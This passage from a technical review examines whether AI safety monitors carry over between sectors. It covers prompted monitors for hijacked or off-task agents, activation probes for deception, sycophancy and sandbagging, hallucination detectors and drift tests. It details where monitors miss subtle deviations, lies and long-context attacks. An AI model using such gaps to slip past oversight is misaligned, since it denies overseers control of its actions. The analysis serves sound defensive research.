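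There are reasons to discount the 0.930 slightly. Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so its developers may have refined the wording with that benchmark in mind. Llama may also have an advantage on AgentDrift because a Llama model wrote the sessions, though this can't explain its score on AgentDojo. Finally, the experiment used AlignmentCheck alone and after each run had finished, whereas Meta designed it as part of a larger security system.

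### Detecting an error and locating it

A different experiment favours trained monitors. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary agent mistakes, such as faulty reasoning, needless repetition or continuing after a task is finished. They took correct sessions, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model write what followed. The resulting 63,484 sessions, half of them faulty, covered mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and embodied tasks, in which an agent acts on objects in a physical or simulated space.

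Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was fine-tuned on four of the domains and tested on embodied tasks. It got credit for locating an error only if it identified the exact step and gave a roughly correct account of what went wrong.

| | Detection (F1) | Location (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 70.9 | 11.5 |
| Trained on the other four domains | 83.1 | 38.3 |
| Trained with embodied tasks included | 83.8 | 52.5 |

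The target gap is less than one point for detection and 14 points for location. Training on other domains achieved 94% of the possible gain in detection but only 65% in location. A transferred monitor could be enough for a hospital that only wants to know which sessions to review. A hospital that wants to undo the agent's actions from the faulty step onwards would have more reason to collect its own examples.

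The good detection result calls for some caution because one procedure produced the errors in all five domains. The monitor may have learned to detect the join between a correct session and its rewritten ending, a cue that would transfer perfectly to embodied tasks but would not help it detect real mistakes. Liu and colleagues also held out only one domain, and their prompted baseline was a 4-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the models that ran AlignmentCheck. Without training, an 8-billion-parameter model did no better than the smaller one, but this is weak evidence about models many times larger.

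### Training a model that still receives instructions

A developer can also train a language model on labelled cases together with a description of what to look for, which the buyer can then rewrite for a new sector. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026) tested how well this works with Qwen3 models. Each training example contained a question and a conversation, and the model learned to answer with a 1 or 0.

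Training on conversations in which users sought help with cyber attacks also made the models better at recognising dangerous, unrequested actions by AI agents. This gave 75% of the improvement that came from training directly on agent records. Training sets for less similar tasks helped less. Training also improved judgements made after written reasoning, although no training example contained reasoning. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of those judgements rose from 0.84 to 0.94.

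The researchers then mixed agent records with growing amounts of cyber data. Performance on agent records was still improving even when cyber examples outnumbered agent records 14 to 1. This suggests that a hospital with a few hundred labelled sessions would do better to add the bank's data to its own than to choose between them.

The training also caused two kinds of failure, which Martin and Roger call "overflowing" and "sticking". In the first, a model trained to answer whether a conversation involved a cyber attack began to flag chemical harms and misinformation, which its instructions did not cover. In the second, a trained model that was asked whether the user was French kept answering yes to the kinds of harmful conversation it had seen in training, although it had answered the question correctly before training.

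Sticking matters most when two sectors have similar records but different rules. Similar records usually make transfer easier, but they can also make new instructions less effective. In the earlier example, a bank forbids all access to records at night and a hospital allows it. The hospital could write its own rule into the monitor's instructions, but a monitor trained at the bank might keep applying the bank's rule because the records look the same. Martin and Roger believe they avoided sticking in their transfer experiments because agent records look so different from conversations about cyber attacks.

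Further training on general instructions largely removed both failures and only slightly reduced performance on the original task. These results come from a few tasks, none specific to finance or medicine, and mostly from one family of models.

### One monitor for desktop, finance and clinical work

He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, did test a single monitor in both finance and medicine. Their Role-Goal-Evidence monitor checks whether an agent is still doing the task the user authorised. A language model first lists what the task requires. For every step, it then fills in a form about whether the action fits the agent's role, serves the user's goal and rests on evidence in the session. Fixed formulas turn the answers into a deviation score and add it to a running total:

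new total = 0.85 × old total + deviation at this step

The monitor raises an alert if the total reaches 0.65, and other rules can trigger one earlier. Five steps in a row with a deviation of 0.2 trigger an alert, although a single such step would not. The researchers fixed the formulas and limits in advance and used them unchanged in all three domains.

The test of the monitor covered 248 sessions, with 24 to 31 of each kind in each domain. The agent operates a computer in the desktop sessions, answers questions using company reports in the finance sessions, and queries intensive-care records in the clinical sessions. The table shows how many sessions the monitor flagged when GPT-4o filled in the forms.

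| Kind of session | Desktop | Finance | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent departs from the task at a known step | 22 of 24 | 26 of 27 | 30 of 30 |
| Agent only appears to stay on task | 30 of 31 | 1 of 26 | 1 of 30 |
| Normal | 0 of 24 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 30 |

Agents that clearly departed from the task were easy to catch in every domain. In the subtler sessions in the second row, an agent may rely on weak evidence or continue to act after finishing the job, while each step still looks reasonable. On a desktop, the monitor can detect that a setting has changed and the task is complete. In finance and clinical work, the agent mostly reads documents and records, and an unnecessary check looks just like a careful one. In one finance session, the agent made two more checks after finding its answer in five steps. With Qwen3.5-9B filling in the forms, the total peaked at 0.64, just below the limit.

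He and colleagues conclude that no monitor can reliably make this distinction if the environment doesn't show when a task is complete. Their figures suggest that the fixed limits were also partly responsible. When they lowered the limits for the Qwen version, its F1 on the subtle clinical sessions rose from 18 to 42, and it still flagged none of the 30 normal clinical sessions. That is weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate, since a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of normal sessions would still flag none out of 30 about one time in five.

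The comparison with other prompted monitors is informative despite the small samples. He and colleagues gave a language model complete session records and asked whether the agent's conduct was safe. This method's F1 on clear departures averaged about 30 across domains and models, against 86 for their own monitor. They designed the sessions around the failures their monitor measures, which gave it an advantage. Still, asking generally about safety is a poor substitute for asking whether the agent is doing what the user requested.

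Another check tested whether the monitor uses the task description. It replaced the task in each normal session with another from the same domain and left the rest of the session unchanged. In at least 96% of random comparisons, a session with the wrong task scored higher than one with the right task. A hospital could run this check on its own normal sessions without needing any examples of attacks.

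### When a prompted monitor is the better choice

A prompted monitor has the advantage over a trained one when the buyer has no labelled sessions, the tools are new and the data come from a very different setting. It works best if its instructions define bad behaviour relative to the user's request, because each session includes its own request. "Flag any action that the user's task doesn't call for" applies in a hospital as well as a bank, but a weight that a trained monitor learned for one of the bank's payment tools is of no use in the hospital. For a prompted monitor to work, the tool names must be intelligible and the misconduct must be visible in the agent's actions.

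Several results count against prompted monitors. In TrajAD, training on four domains beat prompting in a fifth. In four of AgentDrift's five held-out domains, the step-embedding detector beat the Llama version of AlignmentCheck, a prompted monitor. When trained locally on AgentDojo, the same kind of detector scored 0.956, higher than either version of AlignmentCheck. Prompted models can also misjudge the very cases that matter for false alarms. AgentDrift used a language model to check its labels, and the model got the hard negatives wrong. Changing only the underlying model moved AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo from 10% to 32%.

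These results conflict less than they seem to. The trained monitors that transferred well either moved between domains within one collection or, in Martin and Roger's experiments, still received instructions for the new task. The monitors that fell to chance had moved to data that different people had made by a different method. A hospital that installs a bank's monitor is closer to the second case, which favours starting with a prompted monitor, but the evidence for that comes from one pair of collections and one prompt. The hospital can measure the false-alarm rate on its own normal sessions before anyone relies on the alerts. If the rate were 17%, as it was for Llama on AgentDojo, most alerts would be false unless at least 16% of sessions were hijacked.

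## Monitors that read a model's internal activations

A detector that reads tool names or text can fail in a new sector because the names and words differ. An activation probe might avoid this because it reads the model's internal state. If a model represents "this statement is false" in the same way for a bank balance and a blood test, a probe that learned to recognise falsehoods in finance should also work in medicine. Experimental results range from almost perfect transfer to scores far below chance.

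### How a probe learns a direction

For every token (a word or part of a word), each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. To train a probe, a developer runs labelled texts through the model, records these activations at one layer and often averages them over the tokens of the answer, so that each text becomes a single list x. A logistic regression then finds a list of weights w and a constant b such that

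log-odds that the case is bad = w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products. Geometrically, each text is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions, w is a direction in that space, and the score shows how far along that direction the point lies.

The argument for transfer depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent a concept such as honesty as a direction in activation space. If there is one direction for honesty, labelled examples from any sector should be enough to find it. But logistic regression finds the direction that best separates the classes in its training data, which may not be the honesty direction.

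Suppose the activations contain two independent signals. One tracks dishonesty, and the other tracks a cue, such as a formal tone, that accompanies dishonesty at the bank. Each signal has a standard deviation of 1 among both honest and dishonest answers. At the bank, dishonest answers average 1 higher than honest ones on the dishonesty signal and 2 higher on the cue, so the best probe gives the cue twice as much weight. The table shows the AUROC of this probe and of one that reads only the dishonesty signal.

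| | Probe fitted at the bank | Probe that reads only dishonesty |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Sector where the cue is unrelated to dishonesty | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Sector where the cue accompanies honesty | 0.17 | 0.76 |

A developer with only the bank's data would have no reason to prefer the probe that transfers, because that probe does worse at the bank. Pooling the bank's data with an equal amount from the sector in the last row would solve this problem, because the cue would no longer separate the classes and the fitted probe would detect only dishonesty.

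### Kinds of truth and kinds of lie

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a general truthfulness direction in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They used five sets of examples: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and descriptions of ethical and unethical behaviour. A probe trained on any one set worked well on the other four. Some of these probes also detected deception in other researchers' tests, such as one on insider trading.

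Two further sets gave very different results. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on the five truth types had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these cases. This failure matters in hospitals, where an AI assistant may drop a correct answer when a senior doctor suggests another.

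In the other set, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies. Probes trained on the truth types again did little better than chance, and a probe trained on this set scored about 0.28 when tested on the truth types. A score that low makes sense if the probe had partly learned to recognise true statements, because this set and the truth types give true statements opposite labels. The premise that "bad" means the same thing in both places failed here, so the result is only weak evidence against a general representation of truth.

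Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the sets together, and it performed well on each. A shared direction therefore exists, even though probes trained on single sets often miss it. When the researchers removed the shared directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left, these probes still separated true from false in their own domain but were close to chance in the others. A good test result in the source sector can't show whether a probe has found a shared direction or one that works only in that sector.

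The joint probe was trained on examples from every set, so its success doesn't show that it would work in a sector left out of the training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), an earlier study that Ying and colleagues discuss, offers some evidence that a broadly trained probe might. Probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on unfamiliar data, while those trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well to other tasks. Ying and colleagues still warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new type of deception.

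They also found a measure that explains 98% of the variation in AUROC when probes are transferred between pairs of datasets. It is the correlation, on the target data, between the source probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the target. This is equivalent to comparing the two probes' directions, with more weight on directions along which the target's activations vary more. If the target's own probe is nearly perfect, a source probe whose scores closely follow it must also do well. The measure helps to explain a failure afterwards, but a hospital couldn't use it to forecast one, because training the second probe requires labelled hospital data.

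Chat training may have caused part of the difficulty with sycophancy. In the versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B without chat training, probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, the AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59. How well a probe transfers between two kinds of lie can therefore depend on the model's training as well as on the lies.

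The good transfer among the five types may partly reflect a shared writing style, because a single language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote four of the sets as matched pairs of true and false statements. But the probes also transferred to the ethical examples, which came from an older dataset, so style is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Deception probes in models of four sizes

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports much worse transfer in four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Its three datasets contain different kinds of deception induced by system prompts: false answers given on instruction, deception in role-play, and answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on new cases from its own dataset. The table gives the AUROC after each move to another dataset.

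| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
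| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |
| Mean | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Kumar concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow. The table gives only limited support for this. The mean rises slightly from the smallest model to the 12-billion-parameter one and falls only at 27 billion, and a drop in the largest model of one family isn't enough to establish a trend.

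The lowest scores don't fit the idea of separate directions either. A probe whose direction had nothing to do with the target would score about 0.5. The probe for instructed lies scored 0.147 on contradicted beliefs in the largest model, so reversing its scores would have made it a fairly good detector. But the same test gave 0.753 in the 12-billion-parameter model, so nobody could have known in advance whether to reverse the scores. The invented probe also fell far below chance when its cue became associated with the opposite class. Something in the prompts or the style of the answers may accompany deception in one dataset and honesty in the other, though the matrix can't show what it is.

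### The right direction among the wrong ones

A probe may transfer poorly because the model doesn't represent the information in the new setting, or because the probe reads the wrong part of the activations. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) distinguished between these explanations for Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe on deception in role-play and tested it on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) dataset.

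The top 100 principal components of the role-play activations are the directions along which those activations vary most. Probes trained on target examples using only these components had AUROCs from 0.869 to 0.950. The activations in the new settings therefore contained the information the probes needed, in directions already present in the role-play data.

Next, the researchers looked for components on which a probe trained on role-play would transfer. They added one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled target examples, and used other target examples for the final test. They still trained the probe only on role-play. The average number of components they selected ranged from 8 to 15, depending on the target.

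| Probe trained on role-play | Insider-trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen using target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The middle row is an upper limit, since a hospital without labelled cases couldn't make that choice. If it had enough labels, it could train a local probe instead, which would probably do slightly better. The result is more useful for diagnosing the transfer problem, because it shows that role-play examples were enough to set the weights but not to identify which components to trust. When Yoo and Skapars kept only the components that the original probe relied on most, transfer was no better than with all activations.

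The method in the bottom row needs no target data. For each component, a language model read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference between them and rated how likely it was to apply elsewhere. Keeping the 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit on the insider-trading report, but only 25% on sandbagging. The second insider-trading set is a weak test of the method, because the original probe already scored 0.874 there. The experiment used one model and one source dataset, so it can't show how often such descriptions would help between real sectors.

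### Hallucination detectors in medicine

Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, removed one direction from the activations by calculation instead of choosing which to keep. They trained hallucination detectors on three sets of general questions and tested them on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Their method takes the activations at the last token of the question, q, and at the last token of the answer, a, and subtracts the part of a that lies along q:

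remainder = a − (a·q / q·q) q

A small neural network then classifies what remains of the activations after the question's direction is removed. The reasoning is that much of the difference between subjects lies in the question, so removing its direction should make answers about medicine look more like answers about other subjects. In the two models the researchers examined, average activations did shift less between general and biomedical questions after the removal.

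The table gives the AUROC on BioASQ, averaged over four language models. SAPLMA is an earlier detector that reads the answer's activations without subtracting anything.

| Detector | Trained on BioASQ | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.799 | 0.587 |
| Remainder only | 0.776 | 0.755 |
| Remainder and question | 0.841 | 0.705 |

The target gap is 0.21 for SAPLMA and 0.02 for the remainder alone. Adding the question's activations gave the best detector when the training data came from BioASQ, but made the transferred detector worse. Those activations probably help a detector learn which topics the model gets wrong, but this is of little use when the topics change. As with Abbasi and colleagues' agent monitors, the detector that scored best in its home domain was the wrong choice for a new one.

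These figures come from a single random seed, and the researchers ran the rival detectors themselves. Both the general and biomedical sets consist of questions whose answers can be checked, so the subject changed much more than the task did.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found large drops in probe performance even between medical datasets. They trained logistic probes on three medical language models and one general model, using activations from just before the answer. Of the four datasets, MedMCQA contains questions from medical entrance exams, and MedQA contains questions from US medical licensing exams. The other two are parts of PubMedQA, a collection of questions about biomedical research. One part has labels from experts, and the other has automatically generated questions. Each cell gives the AUROC for two of the medical models, BioMistral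 first and then Meditron.

| Trained on | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA, automatic | PubMedQA, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | **0.722 / 0.612** | 0.614 / 0.511 | 0.632 / 0.696 | 0.491 / 0.502 |
| MedQA | 0.647 / 0.530 | **0.661 / 0.582** | 0.774 / 0.496 | 0.551 / 0.502 |
| PubMedQA, automatic | 0.499 / 0.515 | 0.474 / 0.508 | **0.954 / 0.939** | 0.737 / 0.732 |
| PubMedQA, expert | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.494 / 0.491 | 0.764 / 0.819 | **0.868 / 0.852** |

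The mean AUROC of probes on BioMistral fell from 0.80 on the home dataset to 0.60 on the others, and that of probes on Meditron fell from 0.75 to 0.57. These probes lost 66% and 73% of their margin over chance, not much less than the 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's matrix of six unrelated domains. The probes transferred fairly well between the two parts of PubMedQA, with AUROCs from 0.732 to 0.819, but those trained on either part were close to chance on the exam questions. A supplier's statement that a probe was "tested on medical data" is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on a hospital's own questions. Probes on the general model, Llama-3.1-8B, did better than those on the three medical models, with a mean AUROC of 0.69 after a move.

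The headline scores in the same paper are much higher, at 0.808 for BioMistral and 0.796 for Meditron, because they come from cross-validation on all four datasets together. The datasets have very different hallucination rates. BioMistral hallucinated on 61% of the MedMCQA questions but on fewer than 5% of the automatic PubMedQA ones. A detector that recognised only which dataset a question came from, and used that dataset's hallucination rate as its score, would have an AUROC of 0.72 for BioMistral and 0.77 for Meditron. Most of the apparent success could therefore come from recognising the dataset. Fomin found the same weakness in pooled tests of malicious-prompt detectors.

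Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report no loss in performance for a system called CHECK. Its hallucination classifier uses the probabilities that five language models give to each token of a finished answer, including how uncertain each model is and how much the models disagree, so it isn't an activation probe. The researchers trained it on answers about clinical trials, where its AUROC was 0.95. The AUROC was 0.96 on descriptions of disorders drawn from UMLS, a database of medical terms, and 0.95 on licensing-exam questions, where the classifier had to tell correct options from incorrect ones.

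These features may transfer well because uncertainty and disagreement mean much the same thing in any subject, whereas the activations also encode the subject matter. But the false descriptions of disorders were synthetic and may be easier to detect than a model's own mistakes. The researchers trained new classifiers for a further test on medical conversations, so the high accuracy on that test is not evidence of transfer.

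### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from treating whether a general direction exists and whether a probe trained on one dataset will find it as the same question. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is good evidence that a general direction exists for the kinds of lie they tested. The failures that Kumar and Vankadaru and colleagues report concern probes trained on one dataset at a time. Those failures could occur even if a general direction exists, because Yoo and Skapars's experiment shows that a source probe can fail even when its training data contains usable components.

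How researchers built their datasets probably matters as much as the subject. Four of Ying and colleagues' truth types share a format and an author, so few other differences between them could mislead a probe. Kumar's three datasets differ in prompts, task and kind of deception. Moving a probe from a bank to a hospital changes at least as much as moving it between Kumar's datasets.

The labels also mean different things. "Untruthful" can describe a false statement, an answer that contradicts the model's own belief or a wrong exam answer. But a model may believe its wrong exam answer, in which case there is no lie for a deception probe to detect. Vankadaru and colleagues' probes also read the model before it answers, so they can only detect signs that it is likely to fail, while Yao and colleagues' detectors read the answer as well.

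These results favour training the probe on data from several sectors when the supplier has it. A supplier with data from only one bank cannot tell which of the probe's cues are specific to that bank.

### Longer inputs at Google

A probe can also fail when the subject stays the same and only the form of the input changes. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and conversations to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and set every threshold on short inputs. They then tested the probes on prompts lengthened with large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

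| How the probe combines tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (learned weights) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest attention-weighted average in a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

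Averaging scores across tokens explains the first row. Suppose a harmful request of 1,000 tokens has an average score of 5, and harmless code has an average of −1. In a 900,000-token prompt made up of this request and code, the overall average is −0.99, almost the same as for code alone. The probe's direction may still be right, but averaging over so many harmless tokens hides the request.

Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request wherever it is in the prompt, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to produce one high score. The short-window probe reduces this problem by averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the maximum. It performed almost as well as the probe trained on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much to train as one that used only short prompts.

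No design was best under every change. The short-window probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used known jailbreaks, but 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised in a story. All of these tests concern one kind of misuse. Still, a hospital whose records are much longer than a bank's requests should check how a probe combines tokens before looking for other reasons it might fail.

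### Changing the model and the data together

If the hospital also uses a different language model, an ordinary probe won't work, because its weights apply only to the original model's activations. Even models with the same number of activations per layer use them differently. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 4,096 activations per layer, and the probes performed at chance.

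They describe each text by its relation to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They run the same anchors, 300 or 600 depending on the task, through both models. For each new text, they join the activations from all layers into one list and calculate the angle between that list and the same model's list for each anchor. With 300 anchors, every text becomes 300 angles, whichever model processed it. A probe trained on one model's angles can then be used on another's without labelled examples from the new model.

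The method can still work when both the model and the data change. On sets of trivia questions, the anchored probes predicted the correct answer with an average AUROC of 0.870 when only the data changed, and 0.861 when the model changed as well. For the 0.861 figure, the researchers picked the source model whose probe worked best on their other models. In mathematics, where the earlier comparison of the two changes came from, an ordinary probe scored 0.63 on the new dataset even with the same model. The anchored probe scored about 0.71 there after both changes, so part of its advantage comes from better transfer between datasets.

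Results for safety monitoring were less consistent. Probes that detect unsafe replies scored 0.796 when moved from Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations, to a different model and the curated prompts of BeaverTails, but only 0.651 in the opposite direction. The real conversations lay farther from the BeaverTails anchors than other BeaverTails prompts did, which suggests that the anchors covered them poorly. A hospital could measure this distance on its own unlabelled sessions, though a short distance wouldn't guarantee that the probe works.

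The anchors come from the source data, so the bank would have to give the hospital a few hundred texts to run through its own model. If those texts were real customer sessions, confidentiality could be an obstacle.

Even good anchors don't ensure that two models organize the relevant information alike. When Bakker and Louizos moved their mathematics probe to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, its AUROC was 0.52 on the same kind of problems. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored about 0.79, so the model's activations did contain the relevant information. Trivia probes had transferred to the same model with an average AUROC of 0.94, so success with one monitor is a poor guide to whether the next will work. To find out, the hospital would need its own labelled cases of each kind of misconduct it wants to detect.

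## Drift detectors in finance, healthcare, law and defence

A drift detector compares a new batch of cases with an earlier one. It needs no labelled examples of misconduct, so it seems easier to move between sectors than a classifier or a probe, but its alerts show only that something has changed. Whether the change matters depends on the sector.

### What moves with the detector

The bank's drift detector has four parts: reference data from a normal month, features such as session length, a statistical test, and an alarm setting such as a p-value below 0.05. A hospital that installs all four unchanged could get an alert every normal week. For example, if 70% of the 4,000 sessions in the bank's reference month ended within a minute, but only 40% do in a normal week at the hospital, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of session length is at least 0.30. With 1,000 new sessions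 a week, the detector raises an alert at a gap of about 0.05. The alerts might even stop if a fault made the hospital's assistant end sessions before finishing the task, so that 70% of them ended within a minute, because the hospital's data would then look more like the bank's.

The hospital therefore needs to collect its own reference data, and it has no working drift detector until it has done so. Someone must also judge whether the assistant was working properly while the data were being collected, because the detector will treat any fault present then as normal.

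When the detector uses a reference period from the hospital, only the features, the test and the alarm setting still come from the bank. The test transfers without loss because it contains nothing learned from bank data. If a hospital week comes from the same distribution as the reference period, the chance of a false alert is 5%, as it was at the bank. But few real weeks meet that condition. A winter week with many flu patients will differ from a reference period in June even if the assistant works equally well in both.

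The features are harder to move. A count of payments is always zero at the hospital, so it never shows a change, and the bank had no reason to count messages to nurses. Features taken from text can have the same problem, but it is harder to see. Seldon's *Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the software library Alibi Detect, explains that tests on raw text work poorly. Developers instead use a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the embeddings. The choice of model affects which changes the test can detect. A model trained mostly on financial text might give nearly the same embedding to two very different clinical notes.

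The detector may have been useful at the bank partly because of knowledge that is not in the software. Leest and colleagues found that engineers often write monitoring rules from their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. The reasons for such rules may be recorded only in chat messages and personal notes. Without that knowledge, engineers set thresholds poorly and two-sample tests raise too many alerts. A hospital that adopts the bank's detector will lack the bank's experience of which alerts to ignore, and most of that experience would not apply there anyway.

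### Testing one feature or many

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, handles one feature at a time. To check several features, a developer runs the test on each and corrects for the number of tests, since fifty tests at a 5% limit would often produce a false alert. The Bonferroni correction divides the limit by the number of tests, so with fifty features the detector raises an alert only if at least one p-value is below 0.001.

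The batch size determines how small a change the test can detect. The table shows the approximate gap needed for an alert with 4,000 reference sessions and an overall limit of 5%.

| Sessions in the new batch | One feature | Fifty features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 500 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A small clinic with 50 sessions a week would miss many changes that a large bank would detect with the same software and settings. The clinic could wait until it had 500 sessions, but it would then learn of a problem up to ten weeks late.

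In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared drift tests across batch sizes from 10 to 10,000 images. They altered collections of images, for example by adding noise or removing some images of one class, and tried to detect the changes. To do this, they reduced each image to a short list of numbers and ran a statistical test on those numbers. The approach that worked best took the numbers from the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images.

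A hospital could apply the same idea to the scores of the bank's hijacking monitor. Comparing the hospital's scores with the bank's old ones once, before installation, could show whether the threshold needs resetting, although the old scores are useless as a reference for weekly alerts. In the earlier invented example, every score was 1 higher at the hospital. This produces a gap of about 0.38 between the score curves for normal sessions, which a batch of 50 sessions would almost certainly reveal. The comparison wouldn't show whether the scores had risen because the tools were unfamiliar or because more sessions were hijacked.

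Testing features separately can also miss a change in how they relate to each other. Suppose long sessions used to involve many tool calls and now involve few, while short sessions have changed in the opposite direction. The distributions of session length and tool calls could each stay the same, so a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on either one would miss the change.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares all the features at once. It starts with a measure of how similar two cases are. In the version that Rabanser and colleagues used, the similarity of cases x and y is

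exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ)

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between their lists of features and σ sets the scale. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. The test then calculates

MMD² = average similarity within the reference + average similarity within the new batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose the averages are 0.62, 0.60 and 0.55. MMD² is then 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. To check whether 0.12 is unusually large, the test pools all the cases, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates MMD² each time. If only 12 of 1,000 random splits give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.012 and the detector raises an alert. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of cases, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used MMD only on batches of up to 1,000.

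### Drift testing for defence

DataEval, the toolkit discussed earlier, and Seldon's general-purpose library both offer these two methods. The statistical methods therefore differ little between civilian and military use. DataEval also works with the tools of JATIC, the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), a presentation from the US Defense Department's AI office, describes JATIC as a set of compatible software for testing AI models. It gives three reasons to monitor systems continuously in the field: their software will keep changing through updates and possibly learning, data drift will degrade their performance, and adversaries will adapt to their weaknesses. A later presentation, CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), lists a library by the developer ARiA that checks data sets for similarity, drift and complexity.

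DataEval's documentation gives hypothetical examples of how drift might look in defence. A vehicle detector trained on clear daytime images may encounter heavy fog, which changes how the images look but not which of them contain vehicles. Targets may be much rarer in the field than in the training data. Or a new vehicle may look like a familiar type but need a different label, and a test that checks only the images might miss this change.

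DataEval's advice on choosing a test would apply in any sector. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is most sensitive to changes in the middle of a distribution. For rare and extreme events, DataEval recommends the Anderson–Darling test, which gives more weight to the ends of the distribution but may also react to noise there that doesn't affect performance. A bank worried about a few very unusual sessions and a hospital worried about a gradual change in most of its sessions could therefore reasonably choose different tests.

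One of DataEval's detectors deliberately limits the effect of batch size. It trains a model to compress and reconstruct normal cases, then tests whether the average reconstruction error has risen. The test's formula counts at most 75 cases, however many the batch contains. At a 5% significance level, the average error must therefore rise by at least 1.645/√75, or 0.19 standard deviations, to raise an alert. Without the cap, a batch of 10,000 cases would raise an alert after a rise of only 0.016 standard deviations, which is too small to matter. The cap makes the setting easier to move between a large bank and a small clinic, because both will get alerts at about the same size of change once their batches reach 75 cases.

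### Telling harmful changes from harmless ones

Even a large change in the data may do no harm. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested shift detectors on data sets that included bank marketing, credit default and diabetes readmission. On those three and one other, detectors separated shifted batches from unshifted ones with an AUROC of at least 0.9, although the loss of accuracy stayed below the roughly 4.8 percentage points that the researchers counted as harmful. An organization that investigated every such alert would spend its time on changes that hardly affected its predictions. The user has to decide how large a loss counts as harmful, because a drift test cannot determine that.

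Rabanser and colleagues proposed a simple check for whether a change in the data is harmful. A developer trains a classifier to tell new cases from reference cases, then asks an expert to label the cases it most confidently identifies as new. If the deployed model gets many of those wrong, the change is probably harmful. The check needs some local labels, but only for the cases most likely to be unfamiliar to the model.

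Some later methods, such as Detectron, try to work without new labels. Detectron trains classifiers to agree with the deployed model on familiar data and disagree with it on the new batch, much like the critic that Rosenfeld and Garg used to calculate an error bound. If the classifiers can easily disagree with the model, its predictions on the new cases are probably unreliable. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) describes Detectron as strongest with fewer than 100 cases, which would suit a small clinic.

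Nguyen and colleagues adapted this idea to models that make predictions about tables of data by reading labelled examples alongside the new cases, without separate training for each task. Their monitor, CALD, works as follows:

1. It sets aside some labelled cases from the original setting, called anchors.
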